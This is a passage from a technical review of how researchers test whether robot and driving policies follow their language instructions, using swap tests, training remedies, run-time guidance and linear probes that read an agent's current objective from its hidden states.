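In InstructMove, Zhao and colleagues tested a robot on the kind of instruction it had been trained to follow. They fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations and ran it in 100 fixed scenes, each with one target and five objects from other categories. Under the normal instruction, the robot reached the target in 74% of scenes and lifted it in 48%. When the instruction named a different visible object, the robot reached that object in 72% and lifted it in 53%.

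Picking one of six objects at random would give about 17%. The two reach rates add up to 146%, so in at least 46 scenes the robot reached each of the two objects when told to. "Reach" means coming within a set distance, so in some of those scenes the arm may have passed close to both objects in a single run. Still, a policy that ignored the instruction seems unlikely to produce these numbers.

The other conditions had no valid target. The instruction was either the word "object", empty, or the name of something absent from the scene. The robot still reached some object in 99% to 100% of the scenes and lifted one in 64% to 66%. These lift rates are not comparable with those above, because these runs lasted for the full time limit while runs with a valid target could end earlier. Even so, the results show that language changes which object this policy chooses, but the policy starts a grasp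 even without a valid target. There is therefore reason to expect its hidden states to contain a signal for which object to grasp, but little reason to expect the text to control whether it grasps at all.

The choice also seems to depend on some words more than others. For instructions such as "pick the cup left of the plate", InstructMove shows two objects of the same category, so only the spatial relation identifies the correct one. The four policies that Zhao and colleagues tested reached it in 36% to 51% of runs. Choosing between the two at random would do about as well, although the policies may have chosen correctly in some runs but moved too clumsily to reach the object.

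### Removal, shuffling and swapping in driving

Researchers who work with recorded driving can't rerun a scene with a different instruction. The log contains only one drive per scene, and the instruction describes that drive. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cartender* that a policy can fit such a log equally well whether it uses the instruction or ignores it. They applied three tests to released driving models.

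The removal test deleted the instruction and measured how far the predicted path moved. The shuffling test exchanged instructions between scenes, kept the recorded paths as targets, and measured how much the prediction loss rose. Neither test requires a recording of how the vehicle would have driven under a different instruction. The swapping test gave the model two feasible requests for the same recorded input and counted a success only if the model fulfilled both. It used simple behavioural criteria, such as whether the predicted path slows down, instead of a recorded answer.

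| Model | Average distance from the reference path | Shift after removing the instruction | Pairs with both requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive | 1.41 m | 0.06 m | 21.1% |
| SimLingo | 0.84 m | 2.51 m | 50.0% |
| LMDrive | 0.20 m | 0.18 m | 3.2% |

The rows should not be read as a ranking, because the models ran on different data and Chen and colleagues had to add an instruction input to Qwen-Drive themselves. Still, LMDrive's results show that accuracy on matched data is weak evidence that a model follows instructions. LMDrive stayed closest to the reference path but fulfilled almost no pairs, and shuffling its instructions raised the loss by only 0.011. SimLingo's predictions clearly depended on the instruction in both the removal and shuffling tests, but it still failed at least one request in half the pairs, so a model can depend on the instruction without reliably following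 it.

Chen and colleagues also ran a control model that receives no language. It fulfilled 20.4% of individual requests because the one path it predicted happened to satisfy them. Its paired success was zero, as it must be for any policy that doesn't receive the instruction.

### Remedies in the training data

The most direct remedy is to train the policy on the same scene with different instructions and different correct actions. Few robot datasets contain such examples, so Glossop and colleagues generate them with CAST. CAST finds points in a recorded run where the robot changed direction. A vision-language model takes the view from such a point and proposes another feasible instruction, such as going to a door instead of down a hallway, together with a simple command, such as "turn left". A small policy that follows only simple commands turns the command into a short movement, which becomes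 an alternative ending to the run.

Human judges accepted only about 70% of these counterfactual labels, but the labels still raised success on 27 real-world navigation instructions by 27%. This must mean percentage points, because Glossop and colleagues also describe the gain as roughly a doubling. The results for a robot arm are more informative. The labels doubled the success rate when distractor objects were on the table but made little difference when there were none. We would expect this pattern if the labels improved the use of language and left motor skill about the same.

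Yang and colleagues take their extra supervision from existing demonstrations. They trained their robots on demonstrations in which each coloured cube went only onto the plate of the same colour, then tested them on the twelve combinations in which the colours differed. After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, three VLAs had success rates of 1.1% to 8.4% on these combinations. In one real-robot run, the arm correctly picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one named in the instruction.

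The CRAFT method keeps a camera view fixed and changes the instruction to a new combination. No demonstration shows the correct action for that view and instruction, but another demonstration shows the skill required. CRAFT combines the internal representation produced by the changed instruction with the visual state from that other demonstration, and trains the model to predict the action recorded there. Success on the mixed combinations rose to between 64.3% and 84.2%. On a real robot, it rose from 9 of 60 trials to 43. The method assumes that every task follows the same sequence of operations, such as picking and then placing.

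### Guidance at run time

Fang and colleagues change the actions of a finished policy without changing its weights. They compute one action with the instruction, a_cond, and one without it, a_uncond, and exaggerate the difference by a factor ω:

a = a_uncond + ω·(a_cond − a_uncond)

With ω = 1 this is the original policy. Suppose that the policy would move the gripper 2 cm to the left, towards the familiar object, if given only the scene, and 1 cm to the left if also told to fetch something on the right. With ω = 3, the result is −2 + 3·(−1 + 2) = +1, so the gripper moves 1 cm to the right. If the policy ignores the instruction completely, the difference is zero and guidance has no effect, because it can only amplify an existing dependence on the instruction.

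On LIBERO-CF, guidance raised π0.5's grounding rate from 30.8% to 40.5% when the same policy supplied both actions. Using a separately trained vision-only model for a_uncond raised the grounding rate to 46.3%, and task success from 13.2% to 21.7%. OpenVLA-OFT's grounding rate rose from 4.7% to only 11.3%. Guidance increased the time needed to compute each batch of actions from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and a large ω made the movements less accurate.

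Fang and colleagues also tried blanking out the text at random during training, which is the usual way to prepare image-generation models for this kind of guidance. In CF-Spatial, π0.5's grounding rate dropped from 39.3% to 9.5%, presumably because the training had taught the policy to act without instructions.

The gains vary between policies. When Yang and colleagues tuned the guided version for their cube-and-plate tasks, it reached 66.5% on undemonstrated combinations for one VLA, but less than 7% for the other two.

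### Training the vision-action part first

In many VLAs, the action expert starts from random weights and learns to move and to use language at the same time. Xu and colleagues argue that this leads it to pick up visual shortcuts, and that its training signal damages the backbone's language ability. Their method, APT, first trains the action expert on images and actions alone, with the backbone frozen. It then adds new layers that give the action expert access to the language, and trains on the full data.

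APT was tested on LIBERO-PRO, which either moves the objects or names a different object in the same scene. It succeeded on 27% of runs on average, against 11% for π0.5, 14% for LangForce and 0% for OpenVLA and π0. In the swap tests, where the instruction names a different object, π0.5 scored 0% or 1% in every suite, while APT ranged from 12% on the long tasks to 62% on the spatial ones. These rates count only completed tasks, so they may understate how often a robot chose the right object. In Fang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 touched the instructed object more than twice as often as it finished the task.

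A comparison that isolates this step supports the claim that hiding the language at first helps a policy use it later. On a pick-and-place benchmark with unseen objects, the same architecture succeeded 56% of the time with ordinary joint training and 84% with two-stage training. Part of this gain may come from better movement, since success with familiar objects also rose, from 88% to 98%.

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) protects the backbone differently, by blocking the action expert's training signal from reaching it. The backbone learns instead from actions converted into discrete tokens. The paper reports better language following but calls it "still far from perfect", probably because correlations in the data still lead the model to ignore some instructions. Xu and colleagues also found that blocking the signal isn't enough. In their own architecture, blocking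 alone raised the result on unseen objects only from 56% to 58%.

### Does reinforcement learning strengthen the dependence?

Reinforcement learning could make a VLA rely more or less on the instruction. Using the instruction increases the reward only in scenes that allow several tasks, so further training in other scenes gives the policy no incentive to keep using it.

A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that ran a swap test on the same VLA before and after reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) comes close, comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on unseen objects, new containers and varied phrasings of the instruction. But success under new phrasings doesn't show that a policy uses the instruction, because rephrasing wouldn't affect a policy that ignores it.

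Two recent methods use reinforcement learning to strengthen the link between instruction and action. *CounterAlign* (2026) pairs a demonstrator's actions with mismatched instructions and trains a reward model to tell these pairs from real ones. It then uses that reward to improve the vision-language-action model on existing data. Ordinary imitation trains the policy only on correct pairs, so the policy never learns which actions would violate an instruction.

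Chen and colleagues provide some measurements, but only for one small component of their driving policy, Cartender. The policy learns by imitation to propose several paths, and reinforcement learning trains only the re-ranker, which uses the instruction to reorder them. The reward directly scores agreement with the instruction. A policy trained only to imitate the recorded drives fulfilled both requests in 23.7% of swapped pairs, and adding generated alternatives for the same scenes raised this to 39.5%. The complete system reached 57.0%, compared with 50.0% when the re-ranker learned by imitation instead of from the reward.

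The reward seemed to matter far more for fine distinctions, such as gentle or hard braking, where paired success fell from 35.1% to 4.5% without it. But optimising the same reward by exact calculation instead of sampling also gave only 4.9%. The gain therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the reward, and the result is weak evidence of what happens when reinforcement learning changes all of a VLA's weights.

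Van der Meer and colleagues' small PPO agent shows that reinforcement learning from scratch can produce strong dependence on the instruction when the task requires it. It is not yet known whether reinforcement learning does the same for a VLA that already has visual shortcuts. To test this directly, one could fine-tune two copies of a VLA with reinforcement learning, one in scenes that allow several tasks and the other in scenes that allow only one, and run the same swaps on both before and after.

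### What a pass leaves open

A policy that passes the test depends on its instruction in the tested scenes. In a scene with more clutter or a more familiar object, the same policy may rely on what it sees rather than the instruction, as the LIBERO-CF results show.

Passing a swap test also doesn't show that the policy has the right meaning for the words, since a robot that treats familiar sentences as arbitrary codes would also pass swaps among them. Testing reworded instructions and new combinations makes this explanation less likely, but scores for object choice leave much of an instruction untested. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* separates what a robot should do (which object to handle and what to do with it) from how it should do it (such as the path to take or the place to grasp). A robot told to lift a cup by its handle can touch the right cup and ignore the handle. Similarly,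 when Cartender was asked to slow down either early or late, it produced the right order in only 35% of 32 pairs.

*LA4VLA* (2026) reverses the swap test by keeping a short command fixed, such as one to move an object to the left, and removing the image or replacing it with one that suggests another movement. A policy that has learned what "left" means for its own actions should still move left. If its direction changes with the image, the policy was probably relying on visual cues.

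Failing a swap is also ambiguous, because the robot may be unable to reach the other object or may not know the word for it. An inspector can test whether the robot can reach the object by removing the competing one, as Fang and colleagues did, and can avoid unfamiliar words by using only instructions that the policy carried out in training.

None of these tests identifies an internal mechanism. A policy that stores its target at the first step could give the same results in all five conditions as one that keeps recomputing it, as Sen Sharma and colleagues propose for their coding model. Changing the instruction halfway through a run might distinguish the two, since the first policy would continue to its old target. Learning more than that requires examining the hidden states.

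## Reading the current objective from the agent's hidden states

If swapping the instruction changes what an agent does, something inside its network must carry the difference. When an instruction has several parts, an inspector also wants to know which part the agent is working on at each step. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. It multiplies the hidden state h by a table of weights W, adds a constant to each result, and converts the scores into probabilities p:

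p = softmax(W·h + b)

W has one row for each possible answer, such as "green ball". Softmax exponentiates every score and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities add up to 1. With the 128 memory units of the small BabyAI agent and 24 possible objects, the probe has 24 × (128 + 1) = 3,096 adjustable numbers. Researchers train these on recorded hidden states whose correct answers are known. They also fit such probes to many other properties, including subgoals that were not labeled in the training data, as in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025).

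In 2020, Van der Meer and colleagues made an early and direct attempt to read an agent's current objective from its hidden states. Their agent is the small BabyAI network, trained with PPO. Their probe, which they call a diagnostic classifier, takes the state of the agent's LSTM memory as input.

### Four levels and their labels

The study uses four levels, all built from "go to" instructions.

| Level | Connectors | Targets | Repeated visits |
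|---|---|---|---|
| BEFORE | before | 2 | no |
| MIXED-2 | before, after | 2 | no |
| BEFORE (REPEAT) | before | 2 | twice, thrice |
| MIXED-3 | before, after | 3 | no |

In BEFORE, the object mentioned first is always the first target. MIXED-2 breaks this pattern, because "A after B" makes B the first target. In MIXED-3, the connectors group from the left, so "A before B after C" means "(A before B) after C", and the correct order is C, A, B.

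The label at each step is the object that an agent following the instruction would be heading for. Under the instruction "go to the blue box twice before go to the yellow key", the label stays "blue box" until the agent has made both visits, so it doesn't indicate how many visits remain. The agent, however, has to keep count to switch at the right time.

Van der Meer and colleagues argue that this gives the agent little outside help, since it sees only the final label during training, not the grammar or the record of visits. But the label is quite informative. For a sentence with "after", it identifies which object comes first, which is most of what the word means in these levels. An agent without the labels has to learn that from reward.

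### Probing a finished agent, or training an agent to be probed

Researchers can fit a probe to a trained agent. They run the agent for some episodes, record its hidden states and the labels, and train the probe on the recording. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural log of the probability the probe gives the correct label. It is 0.69 when that probability is 50% and 0.11 when it is 90%. If p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights W is (p − y)·hᵀ. Training uses this gradient to adjust W, adjusts the bias b in the same way, and leaves the hidden state h unchanged.

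Van der Meer and colleagues also trained the probe together with the agent, by adding its error to the PPO loss with a weight β:

L = L_PPO − β · Σ y_c log p_c

The sum runs over all possible objects c. The error now has a second gradient, Wᵀ(p − y), with respect to the hidden state. Training passes this gradient back through the LSTM, the visual layers and the instruction encoder, and changes their weights so that similar situations produce states that are easier for the probe to read. A larger β gives the probe more influence over the network.

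A probe fitted to a finished agent can find information that reward training left in the network. If the probe was trained alongside the agent, its accuracy shows only that the network can encode the objective while the agent does the task, because the researchers trained the network to encode it. Testing whether an existing agent keeps track of its objective therefore requires a probe fitted after the agent's training.

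Van der Meer and colleagues suggest that the added term can be seen as a form of reward shaping. The comparison is loose, because reward shaping changes the rewards for actions, whereas this term acts directly on the hidden states and does not change the rewards.

The study compares a Baseline agent, trained in the ordinary way, with an Aware agent, trained alongside the probe. After training, van der Meer and colleagues froze both agents, recorded a fixed number of episodes from each, and fitted a new probe to each agent's hidden states. The Aware agent's original probe identified the objective consistently in all four levels. The new probe for the Aware agent did slightly worse, which they attribute to the much smaller set of examples, but it still did better than the new probe for the Baseline. The extra loss used to train the Aware agent had therefore made the objective easier to decode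 from its states. The Baseline may still have held the same information in a form that is harder for a linear probe to decode.

### What the extra loss did to behaviour

The table gives success rates for the Baseline, then the Aware agent. The last three columns are for rooms where one object had a colour or type the agent had never encountered in training.

| Level | Familiar objects | New colour | New type | New colour and type |
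|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEFORE | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.31 / 0.41 |
| MIXED-2 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.12 / 0.25 | 0.14 / 0.40 |
| BEFORE (REPEAT) | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.28 / 0.11 |
| MIXED-3 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.48 / 0.54 | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.33 |

With familiar objects, only BEFORE (REPEAT) left much room for improvement. Its success rate rose from 0.71 to 0.81, and the average episode shortened from 50 steps to 36. The gain came from a drop in timeouts, from 21% of episodes to 9%, while failures from visiting an object too early went from 8% to 10%. This is a little surprising, because one might expect a training signal about which object is due to reduce ordering errors first.

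The gain is also uncertain. Van der Meer and colleagues used at least three random seeds, and the standard deviations across training runs were 0.03 for the Baseline agent and 0.10 for the Aware agent. With exactly three seeds, the standard error of the difference is √(0.03²/3 + 0.10²/3) ≈ 0.06, and a 95% confidence interval around the difference of 0.10 would easily include zero.

The results with unfamiliar objects are mixed. The largest gain, from 0.14 to 0.40, was in MIXED-2 with a new colour and type. But in BEFORE (REPEAT) the Aware agent did worse with a new type, and much worse when the colour was new as well. Van der Meer and colleagues describe most of the results on the two harder levels as comparable, even though they include a rise from 0.13 to 0.33 in one level and a fall from 0.28 to 0.11 in the other.

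They also watched the Aware agent in the harder levels and found that it often avoided the familiar object but timed out without reaching the unfamiliar one. They conclude that the agent understood it wasn't yet time to go to the familiar object. That is plausible, but an agent that had learned to avoid one object without identifying the other would time out in the same way.

In a last experiment, the agent had to give its current objective at most three times per training episode instead of at every step. Its hidden states were considerably harder to read than the Aware agent's, though they still differed somewhat from the Baseline's. Yet it generalised about as well as the Aware agent. In BEFORE, it succeeded 52% of the time with a new colour and type, against 41% for the Aware agent. This is weak evidence that readable states may not be what helps with unfamiliar objects, since the agent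 with less readable states should then have gained less. Some of the averages come from as few as two runs.

### When reward is enough

*When Does Reward Teach State?* more cleanly compares training on reward alone with training on reward plus a state-predicting loss. Its agents receive no language, but they also learn by PPO and have a recurrent memory of 128 units. In one family of tasks, the agent reads a binary number digit by digit and controls about half of the digits. It earns a reward if the final number is divisible by k, so it must keep track of the remainder to do well.

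For k = 3, training on reward alone made the remainder about as readable as training with an added loss for predicting it. The added loss raised the reward by only 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable. For k = 11, training on reward alone achieved 31% of the readability achieved with the added loss, and adding the loss raised the reward by 0.43. This fits the BabyAI results, where the labels made no difference to success in the two easy levels and may have helped in the one that requires counting.

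The study also found a warning sign that an inspector can check for before training. In some automata, no input ever leads from two different states to the same one, so the agent must always keep track of its current state. After reward training, the state was poorly readable in 86 of 103 such automata, compared with 20 of 50 others. An instruction with "before" belongs with the others, because a visit to the ball leads to "ball visited" whether or not the agent had already been there. These were random automata, so the rates don't carry over to instructions, but an inspector shouldn't assume that a reward-trained agent has a readable record of its progress, even when this warning sign is absent.

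### Readouts trained into robot policies

Recent work on robots that learn by imitation has revived the idea of training a readout into the policy. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) study world action models, which are robot policies that learn to predict future video as well as actions. They first fitted linear probes to frozen policies to classify whether the object in an image patch was the one named in the instruction. Averaged over all the layers and components they tested, accuracy was 51.5% in a policy that mostly ignored instructions (chance is 50%). It was 77.5% after further training on demonstrations that paired the same scene with different instructions.

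Ji and colleagues then made the readout part of training. Linear readouts at three layers predicted where the instructed object was, and the prediction error was used to update the policy's own weights. This training used recorded images with alternative instructions and an outline of the correct object, so it needed no new demonstrations. On LIBERO-CF, the success rate of one policy, OpenWAM, rose from 5.1% to 65.1%, even though they removed the readouts before the test.

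The effect is much larger than in BabyAI, but OpenWAM started out ignoring most instructions, whereas van der Meer and colleagues' Baseline already followed them. There is also evidence about what the training did inside the network. Let Δ_A be the difference between the hidden states for objects A and B when the instruction names A, and Δ_B the same difference (still A minus B) when it names B. Whatever doesn't depend on the instruction cancels out in

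I = (Δ_A − Δ_B) / 2.

At one layer, the average I grew in length from 3.4 to 14.1 but kept nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. Ji and colleagues conclude that the training mostly amplified a signal that was already there. A trained-in readout can therefore strengthen weak information as well as add new information. The same comparison isn't possible for the Aware agent because it learned the task and the labels together from random weights, so it has no earlier state to compare.

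*EWAM* (2026) trains a robot model to describe its current sub-task in words. Annotators mark checkpoints that divide each long demonstration into phases, and a small text decoder learns to produce the description of the active phase. The main model receives only the overall instruction. A second output predicts the phase number, scaled so that four phases become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Unlike elapsed time, this number should stay at 1/3 while the robot is stuck in the second phase. As with the Aware agent, a correct description shows what the model can learn to report. The decoder also has access to the instruction's tokens, so its description may not come entirely from the part of the model that prepares the actions.

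*CAREL* (Saghafian, Izadi and colleagues, 2024) tracks progress in the instruction text, so the current objective doesn't have to be read from the agent's hidden states. Its agents learn BabyAI tasks by reinforcement learning. A program splits the instruction into sub-tasks at "and" and "then", and at each step scores how well every sub-task matches what the agent has observed. If a score jumps well above its earlier average, the program treats that sub-task as finished and masks its words. For example, if the instruction is to visit a red box and a green ball, then a blue key, the program can mask the words about the box once the agent seems to have reached it. To limit early mistakes, the program masks finished sub-tasks only with a probability that rises during training to at most tanh(1) ≈ 0.76.

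An inspector can read the remaining words to see which tasks the program has not marked as finished. But a false match deletes a task that the agent still has to do, and the agent may be working on something other than the remaining text.

### Information that a linear probe can miss

A linear probe can fail even if the hidden state contains everything needed to work out the current objective. This can happen, for example, when two instructions name the same objects in opposite orders.

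| Instruction | First task finished? | Current objective |
|---|---|---|
| ball before box | no | ball |
| ball before box | yes | box |
| box before ball | no | box |
| box before ball | yes | ball |

Suppose the network stores the instruction in some units and the record of the first visit in others. A linear probe adds one fixed amount to its score for the instruction and another for the visit. But completing the first visit should change the current objective from ball to box under one instruction and from box to ball under the other, and a fixed amount can shift the score in only one direction. The probe therefore gets at most three of the four combinations of instruction and visit status right.

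A probe that succeeds on all four therefore shows that the network has combined the two pieces of information. This may partly explain why the Aware agent's states were easier to read, since its extra loss favours combining them before the probe's single linear step. If a linear probe fails, the inspector can fit another to the simpler question of whether the first task is finished, then look up the objective in the instruction.

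A non-linear probe could combine separate pieces of information in the hidden states, so its success wouldn't show that the agent combines them. It can still help check whether a linear probe failed because it was linear. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, a small non-linear probe also did poorly on 103 of the 106 automata whose state a linear probe couldn't recover well, so linearity wasn't the main problem there.

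### How far elapsed time can get

High accuracy can also be misleading because the current objective changes predictably. For example, an agent might visit the ball and then the box in each 12-step episode, with the switch equally likely to come after step 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8.

Always guessing the first target is correct on 4 to 8 of the 12 steps, or 6 on average, so it scores 50%. Guessing the ball up to step 6 and the box afterwards makes 2, 1, 0, 1 or 2 errors depending on the episode, an average of 1.2, so it scores 10.8/12 = 90%. This rule uses only the step number, not what the agent has visited. A recurrent network can easily keep a rough count of its steps, and a probe can learn to use that count.

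The steps around the switch reveal more. The next table adds a reading that does respond to the visit, but always one step late.

| Reading | All 12 steps | Steps 5 to 8 | Last step before the switch and first step after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first target | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Switch after step 6 | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Responds to the visit one step late | 92% | 80% | 50% |
| Always correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |

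The late reading follows the visits perfectly apart from the delay, even though it looks hardly better than the guess over the whole episode and worse in the last column. An inspector should therefore also compare when the reading changes with when the agent reached the ball. The late reading always changes just after the visit, at step 5 in some episodes and step 9 in others, whereas the guess changes at the same step every time.

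The baseline also affects how good a probe's score looks. *When Does Reward Teach State?* reports the share of the possible improvement over a baseline that a probe achieves, (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline), where the baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In the example, a probe with 96% accuracy achieves 92% of the possible improvement over always naming the first target, but only 60% of the possible improvement over guessing from the step number.

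Van der Meer and colleagues' agents finished BEFORE in about 11 steps on average. The study includes no baseline based on elapsed time, so it's unclear how much of either probe's accuracy depended on the visits. The comparison between the two agents' states is still informative.

### A probe that ignored the instruction

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) show that this problem occurs in a robot model in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They fitted linear probes to π0.5, which learned from demonstrations, to predict progress, defined as the fraction of the demonstration still to come. At an early layer, the probe explained 95% of the variance.

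They then replayed the same images with a different object in the instruction, such as "apple" instead of "pear". A robot that is carrying the pear to the plate has made no progress on a task about the apple, but the probe's output hardly changed. The probe was probably estimating progress from the images alone.

They then retrained the probe at a later layer, adding examples with swapped instructions and labelling them as no progress. The probe learned to tell swapped instructions from the original ones, but the variance it explained under the original instructions fell to 33%. Part of the fall comes from the rough labels and part from the later layer, where progress was already harder to read.

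Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish weak decodability, where a probe works on new data similar to its training data, from strong decodability, where the probe also gives the right answer when the inputs change in a way that should change that answer. Their first probe showed only weak decodability.

Such a probe can still be useful. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a monitor that raises an alarm when the progress read from π0.5 falls too far behind the progress expected at that time. Given one failed and one successful run, the monitor ranked the failed one as more suspicious about 78% to 79% of the time, in simulation and on real robots. Elapsed time may account for some of this result as well. Expected progress increases with time, so even a constant reading would raise the alarm in a run that goes on too long, as failed runs often do.

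### Fitting and checking a probe

Guarding against these problems requires planning the recording as well as the probe. Successive hidden states in an episode are almost identical, so randomly splitting individual steps between training and testing puts near-copies of the test examples in the training set. *When Does Reward Teach State?* therefore splits the data by whole episodes, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

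The inspector should also hold back some instructions for the test. Training episodes might include "green ball before red key" and "blue box before green box", but not "green ball before green box". Every object still has to occur in training as both a first and a second target, or the probe cannot learn what "green ball" looks like in each position. A probe that passes has found something common to different instructions rather than memorised whole sentences.

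The results also depend on who chose the actions in the recorded episodes. A competent agent visits a narrow range of situations, and features of those situations can be mistaken for the objective. *When Does Reward Teach State?* repeated its tests by feeding random play to the same frozen networks, and ten automata that had passed on the agent's own episodes failed. Someone inspecting a BabyAI agent could similarly add episodes in which the platform's bot or a random policy chose the moves.

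The probe's accuracy should be compared with several baselines. A probe on the instruction encoder's output can't detect when the target changes, and one given only the step number lacks information about which objects are involved. A third probe should receive both inputs, because reaching the 90% in the example requires both. Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the network shows how much information random weights preserve. For a VLA, the pretrained model is also a useful comparison. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that progress was already readable to some extent in π0.5's backbone before any training on robot data, and much more so after large-scale robot training.

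Control labels test whether the probe is flexible enough to learn arbitrary answers. *When Does Reward Teach State?* takes this check from a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang. For BabyAI, an inspector could assign a random object to each combination of instruction and visit record, keep the assignments fixed, and train the probe to predict the assigned object. Two different targets from 24 objects give 24 × 23 = 552 ordered pairs, and recording whether the first visit has happened doubles this to 1,104 combinations. If the probe learns these meaningless labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the agent. The check needs the same instructions in training and testing, because the probe couldn't predict a random label for a new instruction.

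Control labels don't replace the other baselines. Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe did far better on the real labels than on shuffled ones, but its predictions still didn't depend on the instruction. A better score on real labels shows that the hidden states contain a real regularity, but that regularity may not represent the agent's current objective.

The most direct check is to change the instruction. The inspector takes a recorded episode, replaces "ball before box" with "box before ball", and runs the recorded observations through the network again. If the network has memory, the rerun must start from the first step so that the hidden state never contains the old instruction. The probe, without retraining, should now predict the box as the current objective. Only the steps before the recorded agent reaches the ball count, because reaching the ball first violates the new instruction.

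### Episodes in which the agent disobeys

A probe for the object the instruction requires and a probe for the object the agent is heading toward give the same answers when the agent follows the instruction. They differ only when the agent goes to the wrong object, which a successful agent rarely does. In BEFORE (REPEAT), about one episode in ten ended with the agent going to the wrong object.

It makes sense to collect these episodes and score the probe on them separately, once against the label and once against the object the agent reached next. If the probe predicts the ball while the agent walks to the box, the prediction may match the label but is wrong about where the agent is going.

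The hidden states of robots that rely on familiar scenes often encode an objective that the robot does not pursue. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave four imitation-trained policies an instruction for a different object in a familiar LIBERO-Object scene. The robot went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, yet linear probes still recovered the newly instructed object from the policies' hidden states with high accuracy. Anyone using the probe to identify the robot's target would have been wrong in most of these trials. Finding out what made the robot choose the original object would require changing the hidden states.

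## What else the latent space contains

A probe for the current objective reads one property of the hidden state. The same vector also has to encode other information the agent needs to act, such as where it is and what is nearby. An inspector who knows about this other information is less likely to mistake the agent's position for its objective, and can probe for other properties when an objective probe fails.

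### Word meanings

*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent trained with reinforcement learning to follow one-word instructions in a simulated 3D room. Each episode has a word and two objects. The agent earns +10 for bumping into the right object, −10 for the wrong one, and 0 if it runs out of time. The 56 words are 40 shapes ("pencil"), 10 colours, 2 patterns, 2 relative shades ("darker") and 2 directions ("left"). The network stores each word as a vector, called its embedding, which starts random and changes during training.

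When Hill and colleagues plotted the trained embeddings in two dimensions, words of the same class lay close together, with shape words apart from colour words, although the agent had never received the classes. This is probably because the network has to process the image in a similar way for all words of a class.

To find out which layers respond to which words, Hill and colleagues built a modified agent. Its visual module has three convolutional layers, and each position i in each layer has a feature vector vᵢ, rescaled to the same length as the word's embedding e. The agent gives that position the weight

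αᵢ = exp(vᵢ · e) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · e),

where the sum runs over all positions in all three layers. The rest of the network receives the visual features only after this weighting, so the weights show how much each layer contributed. Colour and shade words drew more on the early layers, and shape words drew comparatively more on the later ones. With direction words, much less of the activation came from the visual module at all. This makes sense, because an agent told "left" has to find the two objects but doesn't have to recognise them.

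These measurements come from separate agents, each trained on one type of word, so they don't show that a single agent with the full vocabulary divides up its layers in the same way. The original agent has no such weights to check.

Hill and colleagues also tested what a word means to the agent when training leaves its meaning open, using an experiment copied from a study of young children. During training, a made-up word such as "dax" always refers to a black pencil, and the agent sees no other black objects or pencils. The test then offers a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that picks the pencil has tied the word to shape, and one that picks the fork has tied it to colour. Each choice by shape scores +10 and each choice by colour scores −10, averaged over 1,000 episodes. If the agent always picks one of the two and chooses by shape with probability p, the expected score is 10·(2p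 − 1), so a score of −6 means that it chose by shape 20% of the time.

| Other words in training | Preference when told "dax" |
|---|---|
| 8 colours, no shapes | strongly colour |
| 8 colours, 8 shapes | colour |
| 20 shapes, no colours | shape |

The agent preferred colour to shape even after balanced training. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier to learn because it is directly present in the pixels, while the network has to compute shape from them. Ritter and colleagues had found a shape bias in similar visual networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and Hill and colleagues attribute that bias to its many shape-based categories.

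This matters to anyone trying to identify an agent's "concept" of a word. Throughout training, agents with a colour bias and agents with a shape bias both go to the black pencil when told "dax". A probe could recover "black pencil" perfectly from the hidden states of either, but that name was chosen by the person who labelled the data and doesn't show whether the agent relies on colour or shape. A BabyAI probe that outputs "green ball" has the same problem if its data never separate green things from balls. The fork test is also limited because it forces a choice between colour and shape. An agent that picks the black fork may still know something about the shape, and might prefer a black pencil to a black fork.

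### Why a plot is not a test

Hill and colleagues made their plot with t-SNE, a common method for drawing high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. It converts the distances between vectors into neighbour probabilities, which are higher for closer vectors, then moves the plotted points until their own neighbour probabilities match as closely as possible. This mostly preserves which vectors are close together. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them are much less reliable, and can change with the settings and the points' starting positions.

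Some distortion is unavoidable in a flat drawing. A plane can hold at most three points that are all equally far apart, but a space of 55 or more dimensions can hold 56. If 56 words were equally far apart in such a space, any flat drawing of them would put some pairs closer together than others.

Large classes can also easily appear to cluster by chance. If the embeddings were unrelated to word class, the nearest neighbour of a shape word would still be another shape word 39/55 = 71% of the time, because 40 of the 56 words are shapes. "Left" would have "right" as its nearest neighbour only 1/55 = 2% of the time. To test for clustering, an inspector can count how often nearest neighbours in the original space share a class, then shuffle the class labels many times to see how often chance gives a count at least as high.

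A plot can also leave out the information an inspector is looking for. Principal component analysis, another common method, plots the vectors along the directions in which they vary most. Suppose a BabyAI agent's hidden states have a variance of 10 along each of two directions that encode its position, and 1 along a third that encodes its current objective. A two-dimensional plot would show only position and omit the objective, which accounts for 1/21 of the variance, although a linear probe might read the objective perfectly.

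A clear split into two groups is also ambiguous. It could separate steps before the visit to the ball from those after it, early steps from late ones, or steps in the left half of the room from those in the right. A plot is useful for forming such hypotheses, which an inspector can then test with probes on new episodes.

### The layout of the room

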